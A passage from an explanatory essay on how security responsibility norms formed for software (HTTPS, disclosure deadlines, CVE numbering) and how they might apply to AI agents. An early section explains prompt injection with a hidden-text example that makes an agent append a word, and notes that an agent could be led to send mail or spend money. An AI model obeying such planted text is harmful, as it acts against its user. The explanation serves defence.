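# How security responsibility norms emerge, and how fast they could for AI agents

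## What counts as a security responsibility norm

A security responsibility norm is a shared expectation about who must act when software turns out to be insecure. It covers who receives the report, who warns the people at risk, who fixes the product and who bears the loss. Such norms developed for ordinary software over several decades, mostly without an overall plan. Responsibility is harder to assign for AI agents because their vendors say some of the flaws cannot be fixed.

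### Terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a particular product that someone can exploit to break its security. A *weakness* is the general type of flaw that a vulnerability is an instance of. If a shopping site sends its customers' login tokens unencrypted, that site has a vulnerability. The weakness is sending login tokens unencrypted, which thousands of other sites may also do. A *patch* is an update that removes a vulnerability from a product already in use. The *vendor* makes the product or model, and the *deployer* uses it in an organisation or service. A bank that buys a chatbot for its customers is a deployer, while one that builds its own is both vendor and deployer.

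An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to generate text) chooses and carries out actions with tools, such as reading mail or running code. *Prompt injection* is text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had written it. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a pancake recipe on a web page. The page's owner has added, in white text on a white background, a request that any summary end with the word "marmalade". The agent summarises the recipe accurately but adds "marmalade" at the end.

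That is harmless, but an agent that can also send mail or spend money might carry out a worse request in the same way. Vendors struggle to prevent this because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. An *unpatchable flaw* is one that the vendor says no update can remove, because it either can't or won't change the design. The remaining defense is *containment*, which means limiting what a successful attack can do, for instance by making the agent ask before it pays for anything.

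### Four duties

"Responsibility" covers at least four jobs. Accepting reports means giving people who find flaws a working address that someone monitors. Warning the public means telling the people exposed to a flaw while they can still act. Repairing or containing means changing the product or its surroundings so that attacks fail or do less damage. Bearing the loss means paying for the damage when an attack succeeds anyway.

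Different parties can hold different duties. A firm might build a travel-booking agent on another company's language model and sell it to employers. A researcher then finds that a sentence planted in a hotel review can change the booking. The model's maker may have the only inbox for such reports. Only the employer knows which staff used the agent, so any warning has to go through it. The travel firm can cap how much the agent spends without approval. Unless someone else has agreed to cover the loss, the traveller may have to pay for a room in the wrong city.

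So "who is responsible for the security of agents?" has no single answer, and a vendor's acceptance of one duty is weak evidence that it accepts the others. For example, a company can answer every security report within a day but never give refunds.

### When a practice becomes a norm

A norm is a practice that people follow and expect others to follow, with some consequence for breaking it, even if only public complaint. *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore, 2017) stresses that a norm exists only once a relevant group shares this expectation, so nobody can create one just by announcing it. The paper also separates norms from principles. "Information ought to be free" is a principle because it doesn't give anyone in particular anything to do, and neither does "AI agents should be secure." "The vendor replies to a researcher within seven days" could become a norm, because an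 outsider can see which vendors have broken it.

People can share a norm without agreeing on the reasons for it. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Hollis and Finnemore, 2017) gives the example of the expectation that people disclose vulnerabilities responsibly. Companies accept it to protect their profits, some researchers for the reward money and others out of social obligation, governments for national security, and users for their privacy. Conduct is therefore a better guide than motives to whether a norm exists.

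The standard account of how norms grow is the life cycle that the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) describe in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. First, *norm entrepreneurs* campaign for a new standard of behaviour, usually from an organisation that gives them a platform, and try to persuade a critical mass of states. If they succeed, the norm reaches a *tipping point*, followed by a *cascade* in which more states adopt it quickly, less from conviction than because they want legitimacy, wish to conform or care what others think of them. In the last stage, *internalisation*, which many norms never reach, the norm is so ordinary that hardly anyone debates it.

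Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is women's suffrage. Twenty states had adopted it by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it, and that some states matter more than others. Britain and France produced land mines, so their support for the ban in 1997 carried more weight than support from a country without mines.

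All of this concerns states, and much of it needs repair when the actors are firms. There is no fixed list of firms of which to take a third. Firms care about reputation, but they also respond to prices, contracts and the demands of customers. They live under governments that can compel them, whereas states have no such authority over them, so a binding rule for firms may arrive well before any cascade. A single company can also change the costs for everyone else by changing a widely used product. Such a company is a *gatekeeper*: a party whose product or approval others need in order to reach their customers. (Finnemore uses the word for actors who keep a proposed norm off the agenda. The same position serves either purpose.)

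The life cycle model also gives no timetable. Finnemore and Sikkink had no theory of when tipping occurs, and Hollis and Finnemore concede that social science offers little help in forecasting it. Any forecast therefore has to rely on how long comparable norms took, which requires dating them.

### Four markers

Four dates describe the growth of a norm. If they were loosely defined, two people could read the same history and choose dates a decade apart, so each date needs a rule for what to exclude.

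| Marker | Date to record | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | The day someone first shows the weakness in public, by a working attack or a documented incident | A purely theoretical warning; a famous demonstration, if an earlier one exists |
| Written rule | The day a body publishes a text that tells a named class of other parties what to do | A company's policy for itself; a principle that names no actor |
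| Common practice | The first published measure that puts more than half of the relevant group or activity in compliance; for daily data, an average over at least two weeks | A one-day peak; a general impression that "everyone does it" |
| Binding duty | The day from which the parties can no longer opt out, because a law, contract or official order takes effect or a gatekeeper starts to penalise every breach | The announcement of a future rule; a penalty that covers only some breaches |

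Where nobody measured a practice, its date should be a range, from the last source that describes it as unusual to the first that describes it as normal. Every date should also specify which duty it covers, who bears that duty, and whose authority backs it. A norm has arrived when the practice is common and those who break it face some consequence. Until then the case is *unfinished* and gives only a minimum delay.

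The threshold of one half is a convention. It is higher than Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of one third because it marks when a practice has become usual rather than when its spread speeds up.

A company that opens a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, sets none of the four dates, because it has only made a promise about its own conduct and other companies remain free to ignore it. The company may turn out to be a norm entrepreneur, but only later events can show that. If it required all its suppliers to run bounties, the requirement would be a written rule, and it would become a binding duty for those suppliers once the contracts took effect.

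A law that nobody enforces has a date for the written rule and a date for the binding duty, but produces no norm. Copyright on the internet comes close to this. Finnemore notes that lawyers in the field find themselves fighting social norms in favour of file sharing. For such a law, it is better to record the legal date and leave the date for common practice blank. Calling the law binding only after a court imposes the first penalty would make the date harder to agree on, because people disagree far more about what counts as enforcement than about when a statute took effect.

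Conversely, everyone may follow a practice that no one has written down. Hollis and Finnemore describe how network engineers came to prefer one protocol for managing devices through repeated use, although alternatives with fewer security flaws existed. Such a practice can have a date when it became common, but none for a written rule or a binding duty. It is a norm rather than a habit if others expect an engineer who departs from it to explain why.

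### A worked example: encrypting the web

Websites once sent most of their traffic in plain text, which anyone on the same network could read. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, prevents that, but in 2010 many popular sites encrypted little besides the login. After the login, the site gave the browser a cookie, a small token that identifies the logged-in user, and the browser sent it back unencrypted with each request. A stranger on the same open wireless network could copy the cookie and act as that user.

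On 24 October 2010 a developer released Firesheep, a browser extension that let people with no technical skill take over other users' logged-in accounts on open Wi-Fi networks. In the accompanying post, codebutler's *Firesheep* (2010), he argued that websites "have a responsibility to protect the people who depend on their services" and had ignored it for too long. He fits Finnemore and Sikkink's description of norm entrepreneurs, who sometimes have to behave inappropriately to challenge what everyone else accepts, as the suffragettes did when they broke windows.

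Firesheep was not the first demonstration, however. In codebutler's *Firesheep, a day later*, the developer and his colleague Ian Gallagher traced tools and papers on the attack back to at least 2004, and listed further tools from 2007, 2008 and 2009. They wrote that very little changed after any of them. The marker for the first demonstration therefore belongs at 2004 or earlier, and Firesheep was a *catalyst*, an event after which a norm begins to spread much faster. People downloaded it more than 129,000 times in little over a day. In *Firesheep, three weeks later*, Gallagher already saw companies coming round to full encryption. He was not a neutral observer, though, and encryption spread more slowly than the publicity. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the encrypted share of page visits in Chrome at only 30 to 45 per cent in 2015.

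The written rule came on 8 June 2015, when the US government's chief information officer ordered federal agencies to serve all their public sites over HTTPS alone (Scott, 2015, *Policy to Require Secure Connections across Federal Websites and Web Services*). The web at large had written rules by then at the latest, because the order cites earlier policies of internet standards bodies and browser makers. Many norm entrepreneurs were also active by then. *The US government is moving to HTTPS everywhere* (2015), an announcement by the federal digital services office 18F, lists two standards bodies, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, Google and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, among those who commented on the draft.

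Persuasion did not lower the price of offering HTTPS. A site needs a certificate, a signed file that vouches for its identity, and in 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for the simplest kind. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, describes the non-profit service they built to issue certificates free and automatically. The service opened to the public on 3 December 2015 and had issued more than 538 million certificates by January 2019. Over its first four years, the encrypted share of page loads in Chrome roughly doubled, from a starting share of between 30 and 45 per cent. The sudden disappearance of a $178 charge is a simpler explanation for at least part of this rise than Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold, even though the starting share was around that level.

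The two-week rule changes the date assigned to common practice. In Firefox data, HTTPS first accounted for more than half of page loads on a single day in October 2016. The two-week average passed half about three months later, as Threatpost reported, so the marker is dated January 2017. The choice of what to count matters even more. Hunt pointed out in *HTTPS adoption has reached the tipping point* that a few very large sites generated much of the encrypted traffic, so half of page loads did not mean half of websites. Counting sites would give a later date, but page loads are the better measure if the concern is how often users are exposed.

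The duty to encrypt became binding on different dates for federal agencies and private websites. The Office of Management and Budget's *The HTTPS-Only Standard*, the web edition of Scott's order, gave agencies until 31 December 2016 to convert their existing sites. Only 31 per cent of agencies ran encrypted sites when the order came out, according to Dark Reading's *White House Calls For Encryption By Default On Federal Websites*, so for agencies the written rule preceded the practice. Private websites faced no such order, but in September 2016 Google announced that Chrome would eventually mark every unencrypted site as "not secure". Chrome first labelled pages that collected passwords or card numbers, then extended the label to all other unencrypted pages on 24 July 2018. The July 2018 date marks the start of the binding duty for private websites, since the earlier warnings did not cover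 most unencrypted pages.

Google was the gatekeeper that pushed websites to encrypt, but Chrome's label for unencrypted sites cannot have caused the whole shift, because 66 per cent of Firefox page loads were already encrypted by the end of 2017 (EFF, 2017), before the label launched. The threat of the label may well have caused the earlier shift. Google reported in *A milestone for Chrome security* (2018) that 83 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default at the launch, up from 37 when it first gave notice. Free certificates were spreading over the same months, however, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. The label mattered most for site owners who had no other reason to encrypt. Some sites still did not switch. Thompson and colleagues found that progress had largely stalled since about 2020, with HTTPS use at 95 to 99 per cent, and announced that from October 2026 Chrome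 would by default ask users before their first visit to a public site without encryption.

The four duties fell to different parties. Website owners made the repair, using free certificates from a non-profit that Google helped to fund. The browser maker, not the owners of the insecure sites, gave the warning. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2010) told users that the real solution lay with the websites, but that users also had a role in protecting themselves. People whose accounts were entered by strangers still bore the loss, and neither the federal order nor the browser label offered them anything.

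## How disclosure deadlines became normal practice

Website owners could learn about Firesheep at the same time as everyone else. With most vulnerabilities, the vendor hears first, and someone has to decide when to tell the public. In *full disclosure*, the finder publishes every detail at once. In *coordinated disclosure*, which most people called "responsible disclosure" until about 2010, the finder tells the vendor first and the public later, on an agreed or announced date. The period of secrecy is an *embargo*. Finders now commonly announce a deadline and publish when it runs out, even if the vendor hasn't finished the patch. This practice became common only after more than twenty years of proposals.

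### From secrecy to Bugtraq

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. According to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, it infected several thousand machines through known vulnerabilities and weak passwords. The US Defense Department's research agency then set up a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Finders could report flaws to the centre, and its staff would contact the vendors, but there was no limit on how long a vendor could take.

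Outsiders learned little in those years. flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, a blogger's reconstruction of the period, cites a January 1990 notice that gave no details of the flaw in an industrial control system from Texas Instruments. Members of Zardoz, a closed mailing list that started in 1989, shared more with each other but argued over whether to post full instructions that might reach the wrong people.

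Bugtraq, an open mailing list where anyone could report a flaw, started in 1993. One of the blogger's correspondents says it was a response to CERT's poor record of publishing, and that it shut down a secret trade in vulnerabilities by making reporting so easy. These are participants' recollections, so the motives are less certain than the dates. Bugtraq spread the practice of full disclosure, but it had no rule about what a finder owed the vendor before publishing.

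### Two rules in 2000

Vendors soon began to claim that finders had to give them notice before publishing. On 12 June 2000, a researcher who used the name rain forest puppy (2000) complained in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* that vendors kept telling finders "we were never given a chance", or cited an unwritten standard of a certain number of days' notice. He wrote his own standard. According to the wording reproduced on the wiki of ILIAS, an open-source learning platform, the finder could publish if a vendor went five working days without any communication. A vendor that kept talking could ask for more time.

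RFPolicy thus set a deadline for vendors to reply to a report, but not for them to fix the flaw. *RFPolicy v2.0* followed in October, with looser timeframes and stricter communication requirements. Its author said he didn't want to force the policy on anyone, but he encouraged others to use or change it.

CERT/CC went further the same autumn. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that from 9 October the centre would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It would move the date for active attacks, especially serious or trivial flaws, and flaws that required a change to an established standard. CERT/CC reasoned that 45 days was usually enough for a fix but still "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization to meet", as Route Fifty (2000) reported. The centre has kept the 45-day deadline ever since, with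 the same wording in its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. But other organisations did not settle on 45 days, and vendors could negotiate a different date.

### The argument over publishing details

In October 2001 Culp, the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, tried to shift the norm toward publishing less detail. Code Red, Nimda and three other worms had done great damage within a year. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) blamed the people who had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaws. He wanted finders to keep announcing which products had a flaw, what an attacker could do with it and how to fix it, but to stop publishing instructions for exploiting it.

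Culp compared such publication to shouting "fire" in a crowded movie house. Elias Levy, who had run Bugtraq, replied that Culp had missed the fact that the movie house was on fire, and said Culp preferred an "information dictatorship" (Levy, 2001). eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes.

The case for full disclosure has three main premises, and its opponents had a reply to each.

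1. *Attackers may already know about the flaw, so secrecy mostly keeps its victims ignorant.* Microsoft's reply, in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), was that limited attacks might indeed go unnoticed, but that ten years of experience showed exploitation rising significantly once details were public. The disagreement is about how often two people find the same flaw independently, which neither side measured.
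2. *Users can protect themselves if they know the details.* Culp answered that in the vast majority of cases only a patch helps, and that administrators need to know how an attack works about as much as someone taking an aspirin needs to know how to cause a headache. Google later listed things users could do without a patch, such as switching off a service or restricting access to it. Those steps require an early warning, but not necessarily a working exploit.
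3. *The threat of publication makes vendors repair flaws faster.* Culp predicted the reverse: if openness led to attacks, vendors would become less open. Later experience favours the premise, although the evidence has gaps.

Coordinated disclosure also has premises that its critics disputed.

1. *Most customers are safe only once they have an update, so publication should wait for one.* This assumes that the vendor will produce one. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) reported that more and more vendors were citing the principle to delay repairs indefinitely, sometimes for years.
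2. *Vendors need time for testing.* Katie Moussouris of Microsoft noted in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that a test failure rate of even 1 per cent could affect millions of customers. Google's engineers accepted the difficulty but said it justified a longer deadline, not an absent one.
3. *Criminals use what researchers publish.* Culp found that the worms of 2001 reused published techniques and in some cases the same file names. But by his own account vendors had released the patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before. A rule that finders must wait for a patch would not have stopped those worms. Only a ban on publishing exploits at any time might have, and few researchers would have agreed to that.

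### A draft that satisfied nobody

Two researchers tried to settle the matter by consensus. In February 2002 Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit that does technical work for the US government, and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards. The draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002), proposed that a vendor must acknowledge a report within seven days and should try to resolve the flaw within thirty. A vendor that missed the thirty days had to give specific reasons. Vendors could also ask the finder to withhold details for up to thirty days so that customers had time to install the patch. Finders were to extend the deadline for any vendor acting in good faith.

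Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft in mid-March (Fisher 2002, *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*). Some of the trouble was procedural. The IETF's security director complained that they had not first asked IETF members for their views, and told IT World Canada that the organisation was "not a rubber stamp". Christey said that a leak to the press had forced them to act. The director also called Microsoft a driving force behind the draft. Christey acknowledged that Microsoft had helped, but said that he and Wysopal were the main authors.

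Christey's own explanation, in a December message (Christey 2002, *Status of draft-christey-wysopal-vuln-disclosure-00.txt*), was that many IETF members doubted whether a body for technical protocols should rule on "human practices" at all. Disputes over the draft's content must also have played a part, and another standards body would have faced them too. In the same message he wrote that even thirty days' notice was controversial, because some researchers wanted less and some vendors wanted more. Ten early reviewers had sent 600 comments. According to Information Security News, the Bulgarian researcher Georgi Guninski objected that vendors would use the document to call finders irresponsible and draw attention away from their "buggyware".

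Christey hoped that influential advocates would take up a revised version. Meanwhile the Organization for Internet Safety, a group of software vendors and commercial research firms, was working on its own standards, but by his account it held no open discussion of them. Independent finders had no part in writing these rules, so they had little reason to feel bound by them.

### Threats, silence and bounties

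Some vendors responded to reports by taking legal action against the finder. In 2005 Mike Lynn quit his job at a security company shortly before presenting a flaw in Cisco's routers at the Black Hat conference. Cisco had his slides cut out of the conference materials, and later took legal action against Lynn and the conference, claiming he had disclosed trade secrets. In 2008 the Boston transit authority got a restraining order to stop three MIT students from presenting flaws in its tickets. The authority had included the students' slides in its complaint, and they leaked online. The students had contacted the authority only about two weeks before their talk, when researchers customarily gave at least a month, as Duo notes. By 2008 some notice was normal, but a finder who gave it could still be sued.

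Vendors could also ignore reports. Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen, in *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities*, searched 36,191 entries in a public database of exploits for mentions of contact or disclosure. They then read the 4,867 matches by hand, noting when each finder contacted the vendor, when the vendor replied and when a patch appeared. They found that reluctant vendors were still a problem in the 2000s and early 2010s. The entries are good evidence of this, but they don't reliably show how common the problem was. They are finders' own accounts, and all of them ended with a published exploit, so they probably overrepresent disputes.

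Finders nevertheless gained standing during these years. *Wearing Many Hats*, a sociological account by Goerzen and Coleman, describes how hackers of the 1990s became employable, trusted security experts, partly by negotiating the practice of full disclosure and partly by changing their public image. By this account, publishing flaws served as a credential as well as a form of pressure. In a shorter text, Coleman and Goerzen add that the same people shamed vendors into patching, joined the new security industry and helped it write rules for disclosure. These norm entrepreneurs were unusual because their campaign also created their profession. This may explain why the debate was so often about who counted as "responsible", since a vendor that used the word for only some researchers was judging their fitness for work.

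Once finding flaws had become a profession, the people who did it wanted to be paid. Charlie Miller sold a flaw in a common Linux program for $50,000 without knowing whether the price was fair, and described the experience in a 2007 paper. At a conference in 2009, he, Alex Sotirov and Dino Dai Zovi announced "No More Free Bugs". Firms set up bug bounties one by one, each with its own terms. The bounties gave finders a legitimate buyer and a working address for reports.

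But bounties did little to strengthen the duty to warn the public. Most still let the vendor decide whether to publish, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a guide from the disclosure project disclose.io. A finder who accepts those terms gives up the threat to publish in return for the reward.

### Sixty days, then ninety

Google's engineers revived the idea of a fixed deadline in July 2010. They suggested sixty days as a reasonable upper bound for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software, and said Google would support its researchers in publishing an analysis if a vendor missed the deadline or refused to act. They invited other researchers to do the same.

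Microsoft announced its own policy that month, mainly changing the name from "responsible" to "coordinated" disclosure. Moussouris explained that "responsible" was too subjective and that "coordinated" described the work better. She wrote that finder and vendor should try to agree on a timeframe, with no fixed limit, and that publishing before a patch was appropriate mainly when attacks had already begun. An international standard's drafters had already dropped "responsible" from its title.

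The standard ISO/IEC 29147 came out in 2014 and advises vendors on how to receive vulnerability reports and publish fixes. It is the clearest written rule in this history, since RFPolicy and the 45-day deadline were each a single party's own policy and the IETF draft never took effect. Duo's summary of the standard gives no number of days for repair.

Google continued to press for fixed limits. In 2013 two of its engineers proposed a seven-day limit for critical flaws under active attack, as iTnews' *Google: Respond in a week to vulnerabilities* reported. In 2014 the company created Project Zero, a team of full-time researchers who look for serious flaws in any company's software. The team gave each vendor ninety days from the report before publishing the flaw.

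Within months the team was enforcing its deadline. In January 2015 it published three flaws in Apple's OS X days before the company released updates. According to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*, it also published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft had promised to patch it. Virus Bulletin (2015), a security publication, was uncomfortable with Google "unilaterally deciding what's best for the Internet", and doubted that publishing a few days before a patch served everyone. In February Google made two concessions. Deadlines would no longer fall on weekends or public holidays, and a vendor that had scheduled a patch within two weeks after the deadline would get a two-week extension.

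### Whether deadlines speed up repair

According to SecurityWeek, Project Zero had reported 154 flaws by the time of those concessions, and vendors had fixed 85 per cent of them within ninety days. Adobe had fixed all 37 of its Flash Player flaws on time. Willis (2020), a manager of the team, put the overall share at 97.7 per cent by January 2020.

These figures come from the team that set the deadline and cover only the flaws it reported, so they do not show how quickly the same vendors fixed other flaws. A vendor could improve its figures by fixing the flaws Project Zero reported first, a concern vendors raised when the team consulted them in 2026. Still, the rise from 85 to 97.7 per cent shows that most vendors could meet the ninety-day deadline when they had to, contrary to what some had argued.

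In independent research, the economists Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang also concluded in 2010 that vendors release patches sooner once a flaw is public. This is evidence that publication puts pressure on vendors in general, but it gives no particular reason to prefer a ninety-day deadline to a forty-five-day one.

Disclosure deadlines seem to have become common practice between 2010 and 2020, though the evidence doesn't give a more exact date. Google was still inviting others to adopt them in 2010, which suggests that they were unusual then. In 2020, Ruohonen and colleagues described a safety period before publication as a prevalent norm, though not a universal one, even when finder and vendor dealt with each other directly. That same year, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal civilian agencies to publish policies for receiving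 vulnerability reports from outsiders. The order made accepting reports a binding duty for those agencies but placed no obligations on private vendors.

### Why Google's deadline held

The IETF draft needed agreement among people who wanted opposite things. Project Zero could set a ninety-day deadline without anyone's agreement, even if vendors objected, because whoever finds a flaw controls when to publish it.

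Project Zero combined a nearly automatic deadline with a steady supply of serious flaws in the products of the same large companies. A vendor that expects dozens of such reports a year, rather than one in a decade, finds it cheaper to reorganise how it makes patches than to treat each report as an emergency. Project Zero's willingness to act alone doesn't fully explain its influence, since CERT/CC had also acted alone fourteen years earlier, though it let vendors negotiate another date. Google's sixty-day deadline of 2010 was a suggestion, with no permanent team to apply it to vendor after vendor.

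Money probably mattered too. Lynn left his job before he gave his talk, and the MIT students faced a public authority's lawyers. Project Zero's researchers, however, published as employees of one of the richest companies in the world, so a legal threat that could silence a student was unlikely to stop them.

The policy was also easier to accept than its critics expected. Google applied the same deadline to Chrome and Android, so competitors could not easily say it was singling them out. It compromised on small points, such as deadlines that fell on weekends, but kept the principle. Fixes had also become easier to deliver. Windows had offered automatic updates since 2000, and Chrome installed its own. No one has tested these explanations against a case where a poorer or less consistent organisation adopted the same policy, so how much weight to give each one is a matter of judgement.

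Others then copied the ninety-day deadline. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* calls it the industry standard and recommends it to researchers when a vendor has published no timeline.

### Embargoes since 2025

Project Zero changed its policy in 2021 to give users more time to install patches. If a vendor fixed a flaw within ninety days, the team would wait thirty days after the patch before publishing details. Fixes were still often delayed between companies. A chipmaker might fix a driver, for example, while phone makers took months to pass the fix on to their customers. In July 2025 the team therefore began to announce each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The announcement named the vendor, the product and the deadline but did not describe the flaw. Willis (2025) argued that this would alert companies further down the supply chain without helping attackers.

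A year later, even a hint about an unpatched flaw looked risky. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) relayed an open-source developer's discovery that his AI agents could find a flaw well before the public patch, given only a rough idea of what it was about. The programmer Simon Willison commented that such speed appeared incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes. Project Zero's announcements are vaguer than the hint those agents had. An entry in its *Reporting Transparency* list, which the team was still updating in November 2026, may name only "macOS Frameworks". But whether such a list is safe now depends on how little information a model needs to find a flaw.

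Patches are a much better clue. Christey and Wysopal warned in 2002 that anyone with a patch could work backwards from it to the flaw. Language models have made this so fast that Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, treats the time from patch to exploit as roughly zero. On 13 November 2026 Project Zero therefore abolished the extra thirty days, and its deadline for publication now runs from the report, whether or not the flaw is fixed. The team also has no time to negotiate over each vulnerability, because it finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year.

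Three days later Anthropic, an AI company whose models also find flaws in other people's software, shortened its own deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives rediscovery as a main reason, since other models will increasingly find the same bugs that one model can find. This strengthens the first premise of the full-disclosure argument, which people had debated for decades with little data. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still wait after a patch before publishing full technical details, but for 30 days instead of 45.

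| Who sets the deadline | Days from report to publication | When the date can move |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | Active attacks, unusually serious or trivial flaws, changes to a standard |
| Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from finders | 120 | Not stated in the disclose.io guide |
| Project Zero | 90; then 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | Active attacks, details already public, the vendor's own request, rare exceptions for hardware |
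| Anthropic | 90; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others | Active attacks (seven days), flaws that take longer to fix |

Vendors persuaded Project Zero to shorten its deadline in stages. They feared that an immediate cut would expose users to attacks on unfixed flaws. They also warned that a company with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich accepts that secrecy still has some short-term value, but expects that value to shrink as attackers find more of the same flaws.

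Disclosure deadlines have been hard to apply to design flaws from the start. In 2000, CERT/CC allowed more time for fixes that required changes to standards. Christey and Wysopal asked finders to be patient about insecure design, and Google conceded in 2010 that a design error needs more time than a simple programming mistake. Anthropic will negotiate a timeline with the vendor if the repair requires a new specification. All of them assume that a repair will come eventually. Project Zero's new rule does not depend on one, and the team urges vendors to plan ways of protecting users without a patch. If a vendor says that no update can remove a flaw, this kind of deadline can still lead to a public warning, though not to a repair.

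## How software flaws came to be numbered and listed

A disclosure deadline makes a flaw public, but a warning is of little use to people who can't tell which flaw it describes. In the 1990s, each security tool and mailing list had its own names for flaws, so people often couldn't tell whether two warnings described the same one.

### One flaw under three names

David Mann and Steven Christey ran into this problem at MITRE three years before Christey co-wrote the failed disclosure draft. They wanted to combine the output of several security tools in one database to protect MITRE's own network. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) gave the example of a 1991 flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One company's database listed it as "nfs-guess", another company's scanner listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check", and CERT covered it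 with other flaws in an advisory called "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Only an expert who read all three descriptions could tell that they overlapped.

Even counting the flaws was hard. The scanner had 13 separate tests for NFS problems, and its manual cited the same six CERT advisories for each of them. A search for NFS flaws returned 20 results in one database and four in another. Connecting such databases meant matching the entries of every pair. Ten databases would need 45 sets of matches, but only ten if each database were matched to one shared list.

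Other researchers were trying to classify flaws properly, but Mann and Christey thought a plain list of names could come first. They pointed out that Lavoisier and his colleagues had listed 33 chemical elements in 1787, more than eighty years before Mendeleev published the periodic table. Their list of flaws would serve only to link other databases. It had to be public, because some of the most complete databases belonged to companies that did not allow free copying.

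Mann and Christey also made each entry more specific than a general type of flaw, such as "buffer overflow", but less specific than an individual fault in one piece of code. The list therefore numbers vulnerabilities, and MITRE catalogues the general types, called weaknesses, separately in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE).

The list opened to the public in September 1999 as Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), with 321 entries. Some toolmakers had doubts, including Marcus Ranum, who wrote on a mailing list that October that his team probably wouldn't adopt the new names without huge demand, since it would first have to get more than 500 items added to the list. He expected other vendors to "wait and see". Doty (1999) replied to his message in *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*. But by December 2000, 29 organisations had declared 43 products compatible with the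 list, according to the CVE Program's *History*.

Christey succeeded with the list but failed with the disclosure draft, although both needed competing companies to cooperate. The most likely reason is that a toolmaker could add CVE IDs next to its own names for flaws without giving anything up, whereas a disclosure deadline restricted both vendors and finders. It also helped that MITRE did not compete with the vendors, as Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009) noted.

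### From report to scanner

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, released a fix for CVE-2026-109618. The flaw allowed attackers to run their own code on a web server. Rijo (2026), in *CVE*, uses this ID as an example and describes the usual route from a report to a public entry:

1. *Report.* A researcher or the vendor's own staff report the flaw to the vendor or to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that may assign IDs within an agreed scope. Most CNAs are vendors that number the flaws in their own products.
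2. *Reservation.* The CNA reserves an ID, often weeks before anything becomes public. The ID consists of a year and a serial number, and gives no hint of how serious the flaw is.
3. *Publication.* Once a patch or another form of protection exists, the CNA publishes a record with a description, the affected versions and links to further advice.
4. *Enrichment.* Other organisations add details, such as a severity score, the type of weakness and the product's name in a form that software can read.
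5. *Scanning.* An organisation's scanner compares those product names with the software on its machines and reports any match.

Someone who runs a small news site can therefore learn that its server has CVE-2026-109618 without reading an announcement from the PHP developers.

Most of the enrichment used to happen at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 2005. The NVD copies each new CVE record within about an hour, and analysts then add the details. People can use the CVE list to check whether two warnings concern the same flaw. They were meant to use the NVD to find out whether the flaw affects them and how urgent it is.

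The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures urgency by rating a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. An international association of incident response teams maintains it and published the current version, 4.0, in November 2023. The PHP flaw scored 9.2. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) suggests that such precision is misleading. When the office's evaluators scored the same flaws independently, their scores were consistent only 12 per cent of the time. NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score.

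Numbering has gradually moved from MITRE to the vendors. In the mid-2010s researchers complained that MITRE took too long to assign IDs. Spreading the work among more organisations was an obvious remedy, and The Daily Swig (2019) reported that it was a strategic priority by the list's twentieth anniversary. MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* counted more than 400 of these organisations, called CNAs, in 40 countries in 2024. By August 2026 there were more than 530, including some AI companies. MITRE still numbers flaws that no other CNA covers.

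This arrangement puts vendors in an awkward position. They know their products best, but they are also often the first to decide whether a report about their own product counts as a vulnerability.

### Why a number creates duties

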